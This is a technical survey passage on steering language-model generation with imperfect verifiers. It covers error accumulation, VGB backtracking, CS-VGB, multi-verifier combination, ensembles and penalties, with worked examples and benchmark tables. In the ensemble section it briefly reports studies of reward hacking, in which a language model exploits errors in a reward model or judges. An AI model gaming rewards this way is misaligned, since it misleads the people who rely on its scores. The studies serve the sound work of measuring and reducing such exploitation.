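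total variation distance ≤ (e^(γδ) − 1)/(e^(γδ) + 1) = tanh(γδ/2) ≤ γδ/2

Fadeeva and colleagues prove this bound, which gives the limits of 5 and 46 percentage points stated earlier for exponents of 1 and 10. An exponent of 20 raises the limit to 76 points. When γδ is small, doubling the exponent roughly doubles the maximum distortion.

The length of the text can affect δ, although it doesn't appear in the formula. Fadeeva and colleagues score a solution by multiplying the scores of its steps, so the errors in the logarithms of those scores add up. If each of ten steps can be off by 5%, δ is about 0.5, and with an exponent of 10 the limit is 0.99, which guarantees almost nothing.

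Better sampling can't repair an error in the final score, because the sampler then targets the wrong distribution. In one example, the question is whether "pink" would be on a dictionary page with the guide words "parrot" and "property". A majority vote among unsteered solutions gave the right answer, yes. But the verifier gave higher scores to solutions that considered whether pink was related in meaning to the guide words, and steering by those scores changed the answer to no.

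### A 20% error at every letter

Rohatgi and colleagues use a three-letter alphabet to show how prefix errors accumulate. The base model writes texts of H letters, choosing each letter from a, b and c with equal probability. A text has the attribute if it contains no c. The soft posterior is therefore uniform over all H-letter strings of a's and b's.

After h letters without a c, the true prefix probability is (2/3)^(H−h), because each remaining letter has a 2/3 chance of not being c. Suppose the estimate is correct when the latest letter is b or c, and 20% too high when it is a. The next-token rule then gives a and b relative weights of 1.2 and 1, so the probability of choosing a is 1.2/2.2, or 54.5%, instead of 50%.

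The number of a's in a text of 100 letters now averages 54.5 instead of 50, with a standard deviation of about 5 in both cases, so the averages are 0.91 standard deviations apart. If we treat both counts as normally distributed, their density curves cross halfway between the averages, and the total variation distance is the difference between the areas under them above that point. This is 2Φ(0.91/2) − 1 ≈ 0.35, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

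In texts of 1,000 letters, the output averages 545 a's when it should average 500. The standard deviation is about 16, so the gap is about 2.9 standard deviations, and the distance between the two distributions is 0.85. Texts with at least 523 a's should make up about 8% of the output, but they make up about 92%.

The same 20% error in the final score would do much less harm. If the verifier overrated finished texts that end in "a" and the sampler were otherwise exact, 54.5% of texts would end in "a" instead of 50%. The distance would be 0.045 at any length.

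In Rohatgi and colleagues' example, the distance grows at least in proportion to the relative error times √H, where H is the text length, until it approaches its maximum. Keeping the same accuracy in texts 100 times as long would require estimates with a tenth of the error. A test for the attribute would not reveal the problem, because no output contains a c and only the mix of texts is wrong.

Estimates can also be right but come too late to use. In another of their examples, the base model writes random bits, and the weight of a finished text is e raised to the number of 1s. Under the target distribution, each bit is a 1 with probability 0.73. Suppose the estimate for each prefix ignores the latest bit and gives the true value for the prefix before it. This estimate is never off by more than a factor of two, but it's the same whether the next bit is 0 or 1, so token-by-token sampling gets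 no guidance and produces 1s half the time. The estimate reflects each choice only one bit later, when the sampler can no longer change it.

### Why consistent estimates don't accumulate errors

The true probability for a prefix equals the average of the true probabilities for its one-token extensions, weighted by the language model's next-token probabilities. The estimates in the three-letter example lack this property, which is called consistency.

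If a prefix ends in a, its estimate is 1.2 times its true value. The estimates for its extensions by a and b are 1.2 and 1 times their true values, and the estimate for its extension by c is 0 because c is unacceptable. These average to 1.1 times the prefix's true value. If the prefix ends in b, its estimate equals its true value, but the average over its extensions is again 1.1 times that value.

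The next-token rule rescales the probabilities at every step, which discards the mismatch. With exact values, the numerator at each step cancels the denominator at the next. In this example they don't fully cancel, so each a leaves a factor of 1.2/1.1 (about 1.09) and each b leaves a factor of 1/1.1 (about 0.91). A text of 100 letters, half a's and half b's, gets about two-thirds of its proper probability, and a similar text of 1,000 letters gets about a sixtieth.

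If the estimates are consistent, everything cancels except the score of the finished text. The estimates are then exact for some verifier, though it may not be the one the developer meant to use. The sampler produces this verifier's soft posterior exactly, so the only remaining error is the difference between its final scores and those of the intended verifier. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this error doesn't grow with length.

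One way to guarantee consistency is to train a second language model and use the ratio of its probability for a prefix to the base model's as the estimate. Because next-token probabilities sum to 1, the ratio for a prefix always equals the average of the ratios after one more token, weighted by the base model's probabilities. This may explain why, as Rohatgi and colleagues note, such implicit estimates seem to guide token choices better than separately trained ones, although they may be harder to learn. Nothing forces the estimates of a network trained separately to predict success to be consistent. TRACE computes its sums exactly, but they are consistent only with its hidden Markov model, and a different model generates the text.

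### Shifts among valid texts

A verifier that is never wrong can also give inconsistent estimates if it tests for something different. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a process verifier that checks whether a partial text can still be completed successfully. In token-wise rejection sampling, the model proposes candidates for the next token until the verifier accepts one.

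Token-wise rejection can save a lot of computation. Suppose the model writes random bits and only a string of 20 zeros is valid. On average, generating whole strings until one passes takes about 21 million calls to the model, while token-wise rejection takes 40, two for each bit.

As in the valid-JSON example, the saving can distort the proportions. Suppose the strings have three bits and are valid if they contain at least one zero. Each of the seven valid strings should have probability 1/7. The verifier intervenes only after 11, where it forces the last bit to be 0, so 110 gets probability 1/4 and the other six get 1/8 each.

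In this example, the distortion shrinks as the strings get longer, because the model rarely writes only ones. It can be much more serious in real text. Rohatgi and colleagues had a language model write a one-sentence story without the letter "e". Token-wise blocking produced "hamburgars", because the model had already written most of the word when the "e" in the normal spelling was blocked.

Botta and colleagues propose letting the sampler backtrack when the user needs only one correct proof or program, since the proportions of different outputs may not matter then. When the verifier rejects a partial text, the sampler deletes a fixed number of recent tokens and replaces them with the model's most likely tokens. The replacements are meant to return the model to familiar text, where it makes fewer mistakes. On test cases for Python functions, backtracking improved accuracy, diversity and computational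 efficiency. But the developer has to choose how many tokens to delete each time and how many deletions to allow, and the rule isn't designed to produce any particular distribution.

### Error measures that miss the problem

Before proposing their own form of backtracking, Rohatgi and colleagues ask how accurate the estimates must be for any sampler to succeed. An additive error bound, which limits the absolute difference between the estimate and the true value, is not enough.

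Suppose only one secret string of 40 bits has the attribute. The true prefix probability of its first 20 bits is 2^(−20), or about one in a million. A verifier could return 0 for every prefix of up to 20 bits and the exact value for longer ones, and never be off by more than a millionth. But a sampler would have to guess the first half of the string, which takes about a million attempts.

Measuring errors on a logarithmic scale avoids this problem, but averaging their squares creates another. Suppose the base model rarely starts a text with 0. In the target distribution, half the texts start with 0, and nearly all of those continue with the same secret string. The verifier is exact for texts that start with 1, but for every text that starts with 0, it returns the value that is correct for the secret string.

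The verifier is therefore wrong only about texts that start with 0 and then depart from the secret string. The base model and the target distribution both rarely produce such texts, so the mean squared error is small under either. Yet the estimates contain no information about the secret string, which accounts for at least a quarter of the target distribution. A sampler with exact final scores could eventually recognise the string, but Rohatgi and colleagues expect finding it would still take an impractical number of attempts.

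Their guarantees instead limit relative error in both directions. The weakest version averages this error over texts from the soft posterior. Averaging over the base model's texts wouldn't work, because the estimates could be badly wrong on texts that are rare under the base model but common after steering. This is awkward for developers, who usually train prefix estimates by minimising squared error on the base model's texts.

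A partial remedy is to add ε times the base rate to every estimate. If every additive error is at most ε times the base rate, the corrected estimates satisfy the average relative-error condition. The correction also prevents the sampler from abandoning a prefix because its estimate is mistakenly 0, but the developer needs to know the base rate.

### VGB, a random walk that can delete tokens

In the example of late estimates, the estimate that shows whether a choice was good arrives one token after the choice. VGB, a method by Rohatgi and colleagues, uses this information by allowing the sampler to delete its latest token. It generalises a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989 for sampling solutions to combinatorial problems.

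The possible texts form a tree, with the empty text at the root and finished texts at the leaves. From a partial text s, the walk can move to its parent by deleting a token or to a child by adding one. If F̂ is the estimated prefix probability and p(v | s) is the language model's probability for token v, the relative weights of the moves are:

- delete the last token: F̂(s)
- add token v: p(v | s)F̂(sv)

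Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights gives the probabilities. In the theoretical version, the walk also stays where it is half the time, which ensures that it settles into a stable distribution. Once the text is finished, the walk can only stay there or remove the last token.

The two-word replies from the earlier example show how deletion corrects mistakes. The misleading estimates were 0.8 for "Great" and 0.3 for "No", while the true values were 0.26 and 0.69. The walk still goes to "Great" first 73% of the time. From there, deletion has weight 0.8, adding "question" has weight 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and adding "excuse" has weight 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The estimate for "Great" was too high for its continuations, so when the walk moves, it deletes "Great" 75% of the time. By the same calculation, it deletes "No" only 30% of the time.

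In the long run, these corrections are exact. The walk crosses the link between s and sv equally often in each direction, at a rate proportional to p(sv)F̂(sv), where p(sv) is the base probability of the prefix sv. A finished text x has only one link, so the walk visits it at a rate proportional to p(x)F̂(x). If F̂(x) is the verifier's actual score, f(x), the finished texts follow the soft posterior regardless of the estimates for partial texts.

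#### What the guarantee requires

Wrong estimates for partial texts still slow the walk down. If every estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value and the final scores are exact, the walk needs roughly H²(1 + ε)⁴ steps for a text of H tokens, ignoring logarithmic factors. Estimates that are off by a factor of two can therefore multiply the number of steps by 16, but the developer can make the distance from the soft posterior as small as they like.

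The walk may stop at a partial text. Its chance of stopping at a finished one is only guaranteed to be around 1/H, so the developer may have to run it about H times, for a total of roughly H³ steps. Making the walk spend more time at finished texts reduces the total to H², which Rohatgi and colleagues suspect is a fundamental limit for methods of this kind. Ordinary token-by-token generation takes H steps.

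Acceptance sampling is also exact, but the number of attempts it needs can grow exponentially. In the three-letter example with 100 letters, the base rate is (2/3)^100, so the sampler would need about 4 × 10^17 attempts on average.

"Exact final scores" come from running the verifier on each finished text, and they can still be wrong. VGB removes the errors that come from estimating these scores early, but it reproduces any errors in the scores themselves.

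Rohatgi and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for when the final scores are not exact. If the average relative error is small, VGB gives most texts in the target distribution at least a minimum share of their proper probability. For a text of 100 tokens and an ε of 0.2, texts making up at least 90% of the target distribution have a probability no more than about 69,000 times too low. This bound is loose, but it rules out losses that grow exponentially with length. The number of steps in this theorem grows as H⁵.

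#### Stopping at the first finished text

Rohatgi and colleagues stopped the walk in their experiments as soon as it reached a finished text, which saves time but can bias the output. In the two-word example, the first finished reply begins with "Great" 48% of the time, while the correct rate is 27% and choosing each word once gives 73%. The exact guarantee applies only to a walk that continues past the first finished text.

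### How VGB performs

Rohatgi and colleagues first tested VGB on the three-letter task using trained estimates instead of estimates with a deliberate 20% error. For texts of 5 to 10 letters, VGB's output was closer to the target distribution than the output of token-by-token sampling, and its advantage grew with length. When the networks were trained on 10,000 samples, the number of steps grew roughly with the square of the length, as the theory predicts.

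VGB had a larger advantage on a task with delayed information. The text consists of blocks of four or five bits, and the last bit in each block shows whether the earlier bits contain an odd or even number of 1s. A valid text needs an even number in every block. Neural networks quickly learn to read the last bit but are slow to learn to predict it. During that stage of training, token-by-token sampling gets each block right only by chance, so it has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting ten blocks right. VGB detects each failure one bit later and deletes it. It found valid texts in less time, even counting the extra computation.

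The most detailed results come from a balanced-brackets task. A small language model, trained mostly on square brackets, had to complete a string that began with 16 round brackets. A network trained on 10,000 completions supplied the estimates. The table covers 3,000 completions per method, without exact final scores. Best-of-N picks the highest-rated of eight candidates for each token, and momentum makes the walk less likely to reverse direction.

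| Method | Correct | Different correct completions | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Token-by-token sampling | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| Best-of-N for each token | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |

VGB was almost as accurate as best-of-N and produced over seven times as many different answers. Momentum reduced the number of steps by 80% and kept most of the variety.

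A second test used exact final scores and, for 12 beginnings, compared where the opening brackets fell with where they should have fallen. VGB had a smaller error than token-by-token sampling on all 12, averaging 0.25 compared with 0.39. Momentum removed this advantage. VGB averaged 416 steps in this test, while acceptance sampling, which has no error, averaged 604. For short texts with a base rate of a few per cent, a developer who cares about the exact distribution may therefore do better to generate whole texts and reject the failures.

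Results on Python test cases were mixed. VGB matched the correct distribution of list lengths better than token-by-token sampling, with an error of 70 instead of 92. The two methods did not clearly differ in the types of object in the lists or in the variety of the tests. In a separate check, VGB was also more accurate when the estimates came from an average of the language model's internal states over all the tokens written so far, but not when they came from the latest token's state alone.

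The story without the letter "e" required no trained estimates. The software's estimate for a partial text with n tokens left was α^n if the text contained no "e", and 0 otherwise. If w is the total probability of the allowed next tokens, the chance of deletion is α/(α + w). With α = 0.5, the walk deletes a token 36% of the time when 90% of the probability is still allowed, and 98% of the time when only 1% is. It therefore tends to delete the start of a word like "hamburger" before misspelling it. For values of α from 0.1 to 0.5, the language model GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's stories more coherent than those from token-wise blocking. A larger model from the same family as the one that generated the stories also assigned VGB's higher probability.

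### Adding noise instead of deleting tokens

*Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (Jeon and Tao, 2026) adapts VGB to continuous data, such as images generated by a diffusion model. Its method, CS-VGB, moves between a series of noise levels, removing noise to make progress and adding noise to backtrack, whereas VGB backtracks by deleting the last token.

Most moves are weighted using the geometric mean of the estimates at both ends. Moves between a finished image and the adjacent noise level use only the exact final score, so in the long run the finished images follow the soft posterior even if the estimates at every noisy level are wrong. Under certain regularity conditions, the distance from the target shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, though more slowly when the estimates are worse.

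CS-VGB requires a way to exactly reverse each generation step. Deleting a token does this for text, but adding noise may not exactly reverse a trained diffusion model's denoising step. Any mismatch can bias the finished images unless the software corrects for it, and the bias disappears as the mismatch approaches zero.

In test problems with a known answer, CS-VGB recovered the correct distribution, while the other verifier-based samplers that Jeon and Tao tried did not. Jeon and Tao also used a search based on CS-VGB to generate images of objects and faces and to plan the movements of several robots. With more computation, its image scores kept rising after the scores of methods that only remove noise had levelled off. These larger experiments measured rewards and task success, so they support CS-VGB as a search method more than as an exact sampler.

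### Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency

Making fewer choices also limits accumulated error. Fadeeva and colleagues' method, Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency, steers whole reasoning steps, and its solutions average 3 to 11 steps, depending on the benchmark. In the three-letter example, ten choices with the same 20% error would produce a distance of only about 0.11.

The software accepts or rejects each proposed step and takes a vote among five solutions. The acceptance probability is (VQ)^γ, where V is the verifier's probability that the step is correct and Q is the estimated chance of reaching the right final answer from there. A network learned to estimate Q from ten continuations of each training prefix.

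V alone is not enough because a correct step may not bring the solution any closer. On a problem about a sequence in which each term is one more than twice the previous one, a search guided only by V kept generating more terms. Every step was correct and scored close to 1, but the search never reached the argument that solves the problem.

Like TRACE's reshaping during generation, the method applies its exponent after averaging instead of before, so exponents above 1 change the target. Suppose that after one step every continuation would score 0.8, while after another half would score 1 and half 0. With γ = 10, the exact rule averages the tenth powers of the scores, which gives 0.11 for the first step and 0.5 for the second, so it favours the second by about 5 to 1. The method instead uses Q^10, where Q is the average score (0.8 for the first step and 0.5 for the second), so it favours the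 first by 110 to 1. Favouring the first step may be sensible for someone who only wants a right answer.

The main alternative is beam search, but Rohatgi and colleagues show that it can fail even with exact prefix probabilities. Suppose the model writes 20 random bits. Texts that start with 1 score 0.002. Texts that start with 0 score 1 if their last ten bits are all 0, and otherwise score 0. The prefix probability is 0.002 after a first bit of 1 and about 0.001 after a first bit of 0, so a beam that keeps 512 or fewer partial texts discards every text that starts with 0 and ends with a score of 0.002. Samples from the soft posterior start with 0 a third of the time, and those samples always score 1.

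Fadeeva and colleagues compared the methods on five reasoning benchmarks, using Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematical language model. The table shows accuracy on two of the benchmarks and average accuracy over all five. Token counts are the average number of tokens generated per problem.

| Method | MATH | ScienceQA | Average | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unsteered solution | 70.6% | 56.0% | 47.9% | 587 |
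| Vote among 25 unsteered solutions | 76.5% | 63.4% | 56.2% | 14,778 |
| Beam search on V | 77.4% | 44.8% | 46.0% | 19,837 |
| Beam search on Q | 80.1% | 64.8% | 58.7% | 12,337 |
| Beam search on Q, then vote | 79.0% | 66.6% | 60.7% | 12,639 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | 78.7% | 65.2% | 57.5% | 15,045 |
| Verifier-guided, γ = 1 | 80.1% | 66.5% | 59.5% | 10,138 |
| Verifier-guided, γ = 5 | 81.2% | 70.1% | 61.9% | 13,839 |
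| Verifier-guided, γ = 10 | 81.1% | 70.3% | 63.1% | 15,179 |
| Verifier-guided, γ = 20 | 80.6% | 69.6% | 62.5% | 16,093 |

The methods differ little on MATH, which is related to the verifier's training data. On ScienceQA, which is outside that data, beam search on V did worse than a single unsteered solution. The verifier-guided method with an exponent of 10 beat the best version of beam search in the table by 2.4 points on average, but it needed about a third more computation, going by Fadeeva and colleagues' estimates. Giving beam search both V and Q before the vote raised its average only to 60.8%.

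As with best-of-N, more computation can make beam search worse. On samples of 100 problems, beam search on V began to lose accuracy when the beam held about five solutions on OlympiadBench, a collection of competition problems, and about three on ScienceQA. The verifier-guided method remained among the best at nearly every budget. When Fadeeva and colleagues added random noise to the verifier's log-odds, both methods generally lost accuracy, but on ScienceQA beam search lost more.

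## Uncertainty about the verifier itself, and several verifiers at once

A developer may have two verifiers that disagree about the same attribute and not know which is right. Suppose a model has two equally likely replies, one casual and one formal. A lenient verifier gives the casual reply a 0.8 probability of being friendly and the formal one 0.2. A strict verifier gives them 0.02 and 0.08. The developer thinks each verifier is equally likely to be the right one. How often the model should send the casual reply then depends on whether the developer averages the verifiers' probabilities before or after conditioning on friendliness.

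### Averaging before or after conditioning

Averaging the two verifiers' scores first gives 0.41 for the casual reply and 0.14 for the formal one. Conditioning on these averages gives the casual reply a probability of 0.41/(0.41 + 0.14), or about 75%. Conditioning on each verifier separately gives it 80% under the lenient verifier and 20% under the strict one, for an average of 50%.

The gap comes from the base rates, which are 0.5 for the lenient verifier and 0.05 for the strict one. Suppose the developer uses acceptance sampling and flips a coin before every attempt to choose the verifier. The lenient verifier accepts half of its attempts and the strict one accepts one in twenty, so the lenient verifier accounts for ten of every eleven accepted replies. If the developer instead flips the coin once and keeps trying until the chosen verifier accepts a reply, each verifier accounts for half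 of the accepted replies.

*Combining Evidence* (Evans and Guo, 2022) gives the general rule for averaging opinions before updating them on data. The result is a weighted average of the separately updated opinions, with each opinion's weight multiplied by the probability it gave to the data, then rescaled so the weights sum to 1. Here the data is that the reply is friendly, and its probability under each verifier is that verifier's base rate. The lenient verifier's weight therefore rises from 50% to 0.5/0.55, or 91%.

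A geometric mean gives the same answer whether the averaging comes before or after the updating. The square roots of 0.8 × 0.02 and 0.2 × 0.08 are both 0.126, so each reply gets 50%. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) explains that this kind of averaging commutes with updating if the weights sum to 1.

But the geometric mean can give a text a larger share of the output than any of the verifiers would alone. Suppose three texts are equally likely, and one verifier scores them 0.5, 0.5 and 0 while another scores them 0.5, 0 and 0.5. Either verifier alone would give the first text half of the output, but the geometric mean gives it all. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) cites a result that no averaging formula can avoid both this kind of inconsistency and dependence on the order.

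### Whether a constraint counts as evidence

Evans and Guo defend the change in weights by arguing that an opinion that made the data likely has predicted better than one that didn't. This argument is convincing when there are data. For example, if we find a reply labelled "friendly" in an old file and don't know which standard the labeller used, the lenient standard is ten times as likely to have produced the label, and the reply is casual with probability 75%.

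Averaging the scores first also works better in practice when nobody has observed anything. The average score is the chance that a reply is friendly, given everything the developer knows. Averaging first makes an expected 34% of the output friendly, while averaging afterwards gives 27.5%, the same as not steering.

The objection is that a developer's wish for friendly replies is no evidence about which verifier is right. Acting as though the lenient verifier were 91% likely to be right can also reduce the share of friendly replies. If the strict verifier is right, averaging first makes 3.5% of replies friendly, compared with 5% for the unsteered model.

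The same problem occurs in planning. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) describes a method that assumes success and infers which actions led to it. Each step counts as "optimal" with probability e^r, where the reward r is at most 0, and the planner conditions on every step being optimal. If an action's outcome depends partly on chance, this conditioning also changes the probabilities of the chance events.

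Suppose a safe action has a reward of −1, and a gamble has an equal chance of 0 or −10. The gamble's average reward is −5, but it has a 0.5 probability of being "optimal", compared with 0.37 for the safe action. A planner with no initial preference would gamble 58% of the time. Levine attributes this to an implicit assumption that the agent can influence how the world responds, and corrects it by holding the gamble's odds at their true values. The planner then gambles less than 2% of the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also calls this optimism an artifact of exact inference.

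Choosing a text can't change which verifier is right, so the same correction applies. It fixes each verifier's credibility at 50% and uses the average of the two log-scores as the reward. With a KL penalty of β = 1, the optimum weights each text by the geometric mean of its scores, which leaves the two replies at 50% each.

Averaging first also requires both verifiers' scales to be trustworthy. If the strict verifier's scores were ten times too low, correcting them to 0.2 and 0.8 would cut the casual reply's share from 75% to 50%. The other two methods give 50% with or without the correction. Averaging first makes sense for a developer who has two calibrated verifiers and wants as many friendly replies as possible on average. Conditioning first is safer when the verifiers are uncalibrated.

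A different objection, from O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu's *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020), is that planning by inference ignores the value of learning what an unknown action does. In their example, one action gives a reward of 1, another gives either always 2 or always −2, and the rest give slightly less than 1. Anyone who will play many times should try the unknown action once. The inference method uses that action's average reward of 0, and with 100 actions and a typical setting it would choose the action about 0.4% of the time.

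Finding out which verifier is right is also easy in the friendliness example. About half of the unsteered replies are friendly if the lenient verifier is right, and one in twenty if the strict one is. If ten people each judge a different unsteered reply and none finds theirs friendly, the strict verifier becomes about 600 times as credible as the lenient one.

### Errors that more outputs don't average away

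Suppose the developer uses the lenient verifier alone and generates 1,000 replies. About 680 of them are friendly if that verifier is right, and about 32 if the strict one is right. The expected number is 356, but the actual number will be far from it. Treating the replies as independent would give a standard deviation of 15, but the true figure is about 324.

Generating more replies reduces the sampling noise but not the uncertainty about the verifier, because every reply depends on the same judgement. Adding verifiers helps to the extent that they make different mistakes.

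Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each judge's error into a part that all the judges share and a part specific to that judge. Averaging J judges divides the variance of the specific part by J and leaves the shared part unchanged. Judges disagree only because of the specific part, so a panel can agree closely and still be wrong. They prove that nothing computed from the scores alone can reveal a shared error, because a shared error changes the scores just as a real difference in quality would.

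Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much error real judges share. Nine language models from seven developers answered 1,000 questions from ChaosNLI, and the paper counted the human majority answer as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. At that correlation, nine judges are worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent ones, and even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions; if their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one.

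The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% predicted for independent judges. On two related sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Standard methods of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall, even with access to the correct answers.

Some of these shared errors may be reasonable minority readings, since ChaosNLI consists of contested questions. But Kohli found about the same effective number of judges, 2.0, when the task was to choose the better of two responses.

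### Ensembles and Bayesian reward models

An ensemble is a set of models whose scores the developer combines. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) tested whether ensembles of reward models prevent reward hacking, in which a language model exploits errors in the reward. The ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately worked better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but even separately pretrained members made similar errors.

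*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) uses an ensemble that takes less compute, with ten small output layers attached to a single frozen language model. The layers give different outputs for the same responses, although their training differed only in randomness. These differences are a useful sign of limited data, but an error in the frozen model would affect all ten layers.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove the corresponding result for KL-penalised rewards. A growing ensemble of reward models approaches the result of optimising the true reward if the models' errors average to zero, or the biased reward if they share a bias. The damage can grow exponentially with the error divided by the penalty β. For example, overrating a text by 0.5 multiplies its weight by 1.6 when β is 1 and by 148 when β is 0.1.

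A Bayesian reward model represents uncertainty within one network by using a range of plausible values for its weights. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) reviews several designs. One of them does this only for a small set of added weights and uses the uncertainty to limit over-optimisation in best-of-N. The paper's own model infers a distribution over rewards from a few examples in the prompt.

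Averaging a classifier's probability over plausible values of its weights pulls uncertain scores towards 0.5. If z, the output before the sigmoid, is equally likely to be 4 or 0, the average probability is 0.74, whereas the sigmoid of the average z is 0.88. Using the average in a soft constraint therefore lowers uncertain high scores, but it also raises uncertain low ones. If z is equally likely to be −4 or 0, the average probability is 0.26 instead of 0.12, which more than doubles the weight the constraint gives the text.

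### Penalties for disagreement and unfamiliar text

A disagreement penalty lowers a text's score when the ensemble's members score it differently. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version that uses the average score and the variance between members, so that one faulty member can't make a bad response look good. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a system for ranking items shown to users, bases its penalty on the standard deviation and trains each member on different data. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't correct any bias shared by all the members.

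In the friendliness example, subtracting one standard deviation leaves each reply with the lower of its two scores, 0.02 for one and 0.08 for the other, so the strict verifier determines the output.

| Rule | Casual replies | Friendly if the lenient verifier is right | Friendly if the strict verifier is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the scores, then condition | 75% | 65% | 3.5% |
| Condition, then average (or use the geometric mean) | 50% | 50% | 5% |
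| Average minus one standard deviation | 20% | 32% | 6.8% |

Compared with the middle row, the penalty gains 1.8 percentage points if the strict verifier is right and loses 18 points if the lenient one is right. That is a poor trade here, but it could be worthwhile if the attribute were safety and the rare failures were very harmful.

Afrin and Shihab found little benefit from penalizing disagreement between judges. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and 44 of the problems had at least one correct answer. Choosing the answer with the highest average score from a panel of five judges gave a correct answer for 12 problems. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement raised this to 13, and using only the judge that had seemed best beforehand lowered it to 9. These differences are within the margin of error. The panel's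 accuracy was, however, 2.8 percentage points higher than the single judges' average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8).

The judges' scores can also overstate the winner's quality by more when there are more candidates. Afrin and Shihab bound the expected overstatement for K candidates by a term proportional to √(log K), which rises by about 40% when K goes from 32 to 1,000.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalise unfamiliar text instead of disagreement. They train a small network to reproduce a reward model's internal features on ordinary answers to GSM8K problems. The network makes larger errors on unusual answers, and they subtract its error from the reward. Each cell in the table gives the best accuracy when choosing among any number of answers up to 512, followed by the accuracy with 512.

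| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the harder mathematics of MATH-500 and the varied reasoning tasks of BigBench-Hard, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar-looking answer would have worked better. Part of the benefit may come from formatting. In one case, the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 a long, wrong answer that wasn't in the required format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th.

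Larger predictor networks reproduced the features with about half the error of smaller ones, but accuracy with 512 answers was lower, at 78% to 80% compared with 81% to 82%. Yu and colleagues suggest that the larger networks also reproduce the features of unusual answers well, which makes those answers harder to detect.

### Multiplying the scores of several attributes

A developer who wants replies to be both polite and helpful needs the probability that a reply has both attributes. The usual method multiplies the two scores, so two scores of 0.5 give 0.25. But two scores of 0.5 are consistent with any joint probability from 0 to 0.5.

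Suppose a politeness verifier and a helpfulness verifier score the reply "Brilliant, send it as it is" to a colleague's draft, and the reply is equally likely to be sincere or sarcastic. A sincere reply would be both polite and helpful, and a sarcastic one would be neither, so each score is 0.5, and so is the joint probability. Helpfulness and harmlessness, by contrast, can exclude each other. Instructions for disabling an alarm are helpful but harmful if they work, and harmless but useless if they don't. Both scores can again be 0.5, but the joint probability is 0.

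Wang and colleagues combine rewards as a logical "and". They acknowledge that separate rewards can't determine the joint probability in general, so they assume that judgements of different attributes are independent for a given prompt and response. Helpfulness and harmlessness can still be correlated across responses, because each response has its own scores.

The assumption holds if the attributes are raters' verdicts and a different randomly chosen rater judges each one. If the same rater judges both, the product is too low, because generous raters tend to approve of both and harsh raters to approve of neither. A verifier's uncertainty about a fact that affects both attributes, such as whether a remark is sarcastic, has the same effect.

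The size of this error differs between texts, so it does not cancel out of the soft posterior as a constant factor would. A reply that is certainly polite and has a 0.4 chance of being helpful gets a product of 0.4, while the possibly sarcastic reply gets 0.25. The true joint probabilities are 0.4 and 0.5, so multiplying ranks the two replies in the wrong order. The error also grows with the number of attributes. If five attributes all depend on whether the remark is sincere, the product is 0.03 but the joint probability is still 0.5.

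Multiplying the classifiers' probabilities has an advantage over the common alternative of adding their outputs before the sigmoid. Wang and colleagues compare a response that scores 0.9 on both attributes with one that scores 0.45 and 0.99. The sums are equal because, before the sigmoid, the rise from 0.9 to 0.99 is as large as the fall from 0.9 to 0.45. The products are 0.81 and 0.45, so multiplication favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8.

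They tested this on helpfulness and harmlessness, counting a response as a win if it beat the starting model's median on both. Adding the logarithms of the probabilities, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, produced wins more often than the best weighted sum of raw rewards, both in training and in choosing the best of up to 191 responses. But neither method models dependence between the judgements, so the experiment doesn't test the independence assumption.

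Kohli tested a similar independence assumption for judges of the same attribute, and it failed badly even after accounting for each question's difficulty. A developer can test independence between two attributes by having people label 100 texts that score about 0.5 on both. About 25 of the texts should have both attributes if independence holds, and about 50 if the attributes have a single shared cause.

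Weng and colleagues multiply prefix probabilities to get text that is political and non-toxic. For unfinished text, multiplying also assumes that the attributes are independent across continuations. If half the continuations are political and toxic and the rest are neither, the product is 0.25, but no continuation is both political and non-toxic.

C3TG combines its attribute models by taking a weighted geometric mean of their next-token probabilities. This is a compromise between the models, not a logical "and". Because the weights sum to 1, each added attribute reduces the relative weight of the others. The rewriting stage then has to resolve conflicts between attributes, so its penalties depend on the measured correlations between them.

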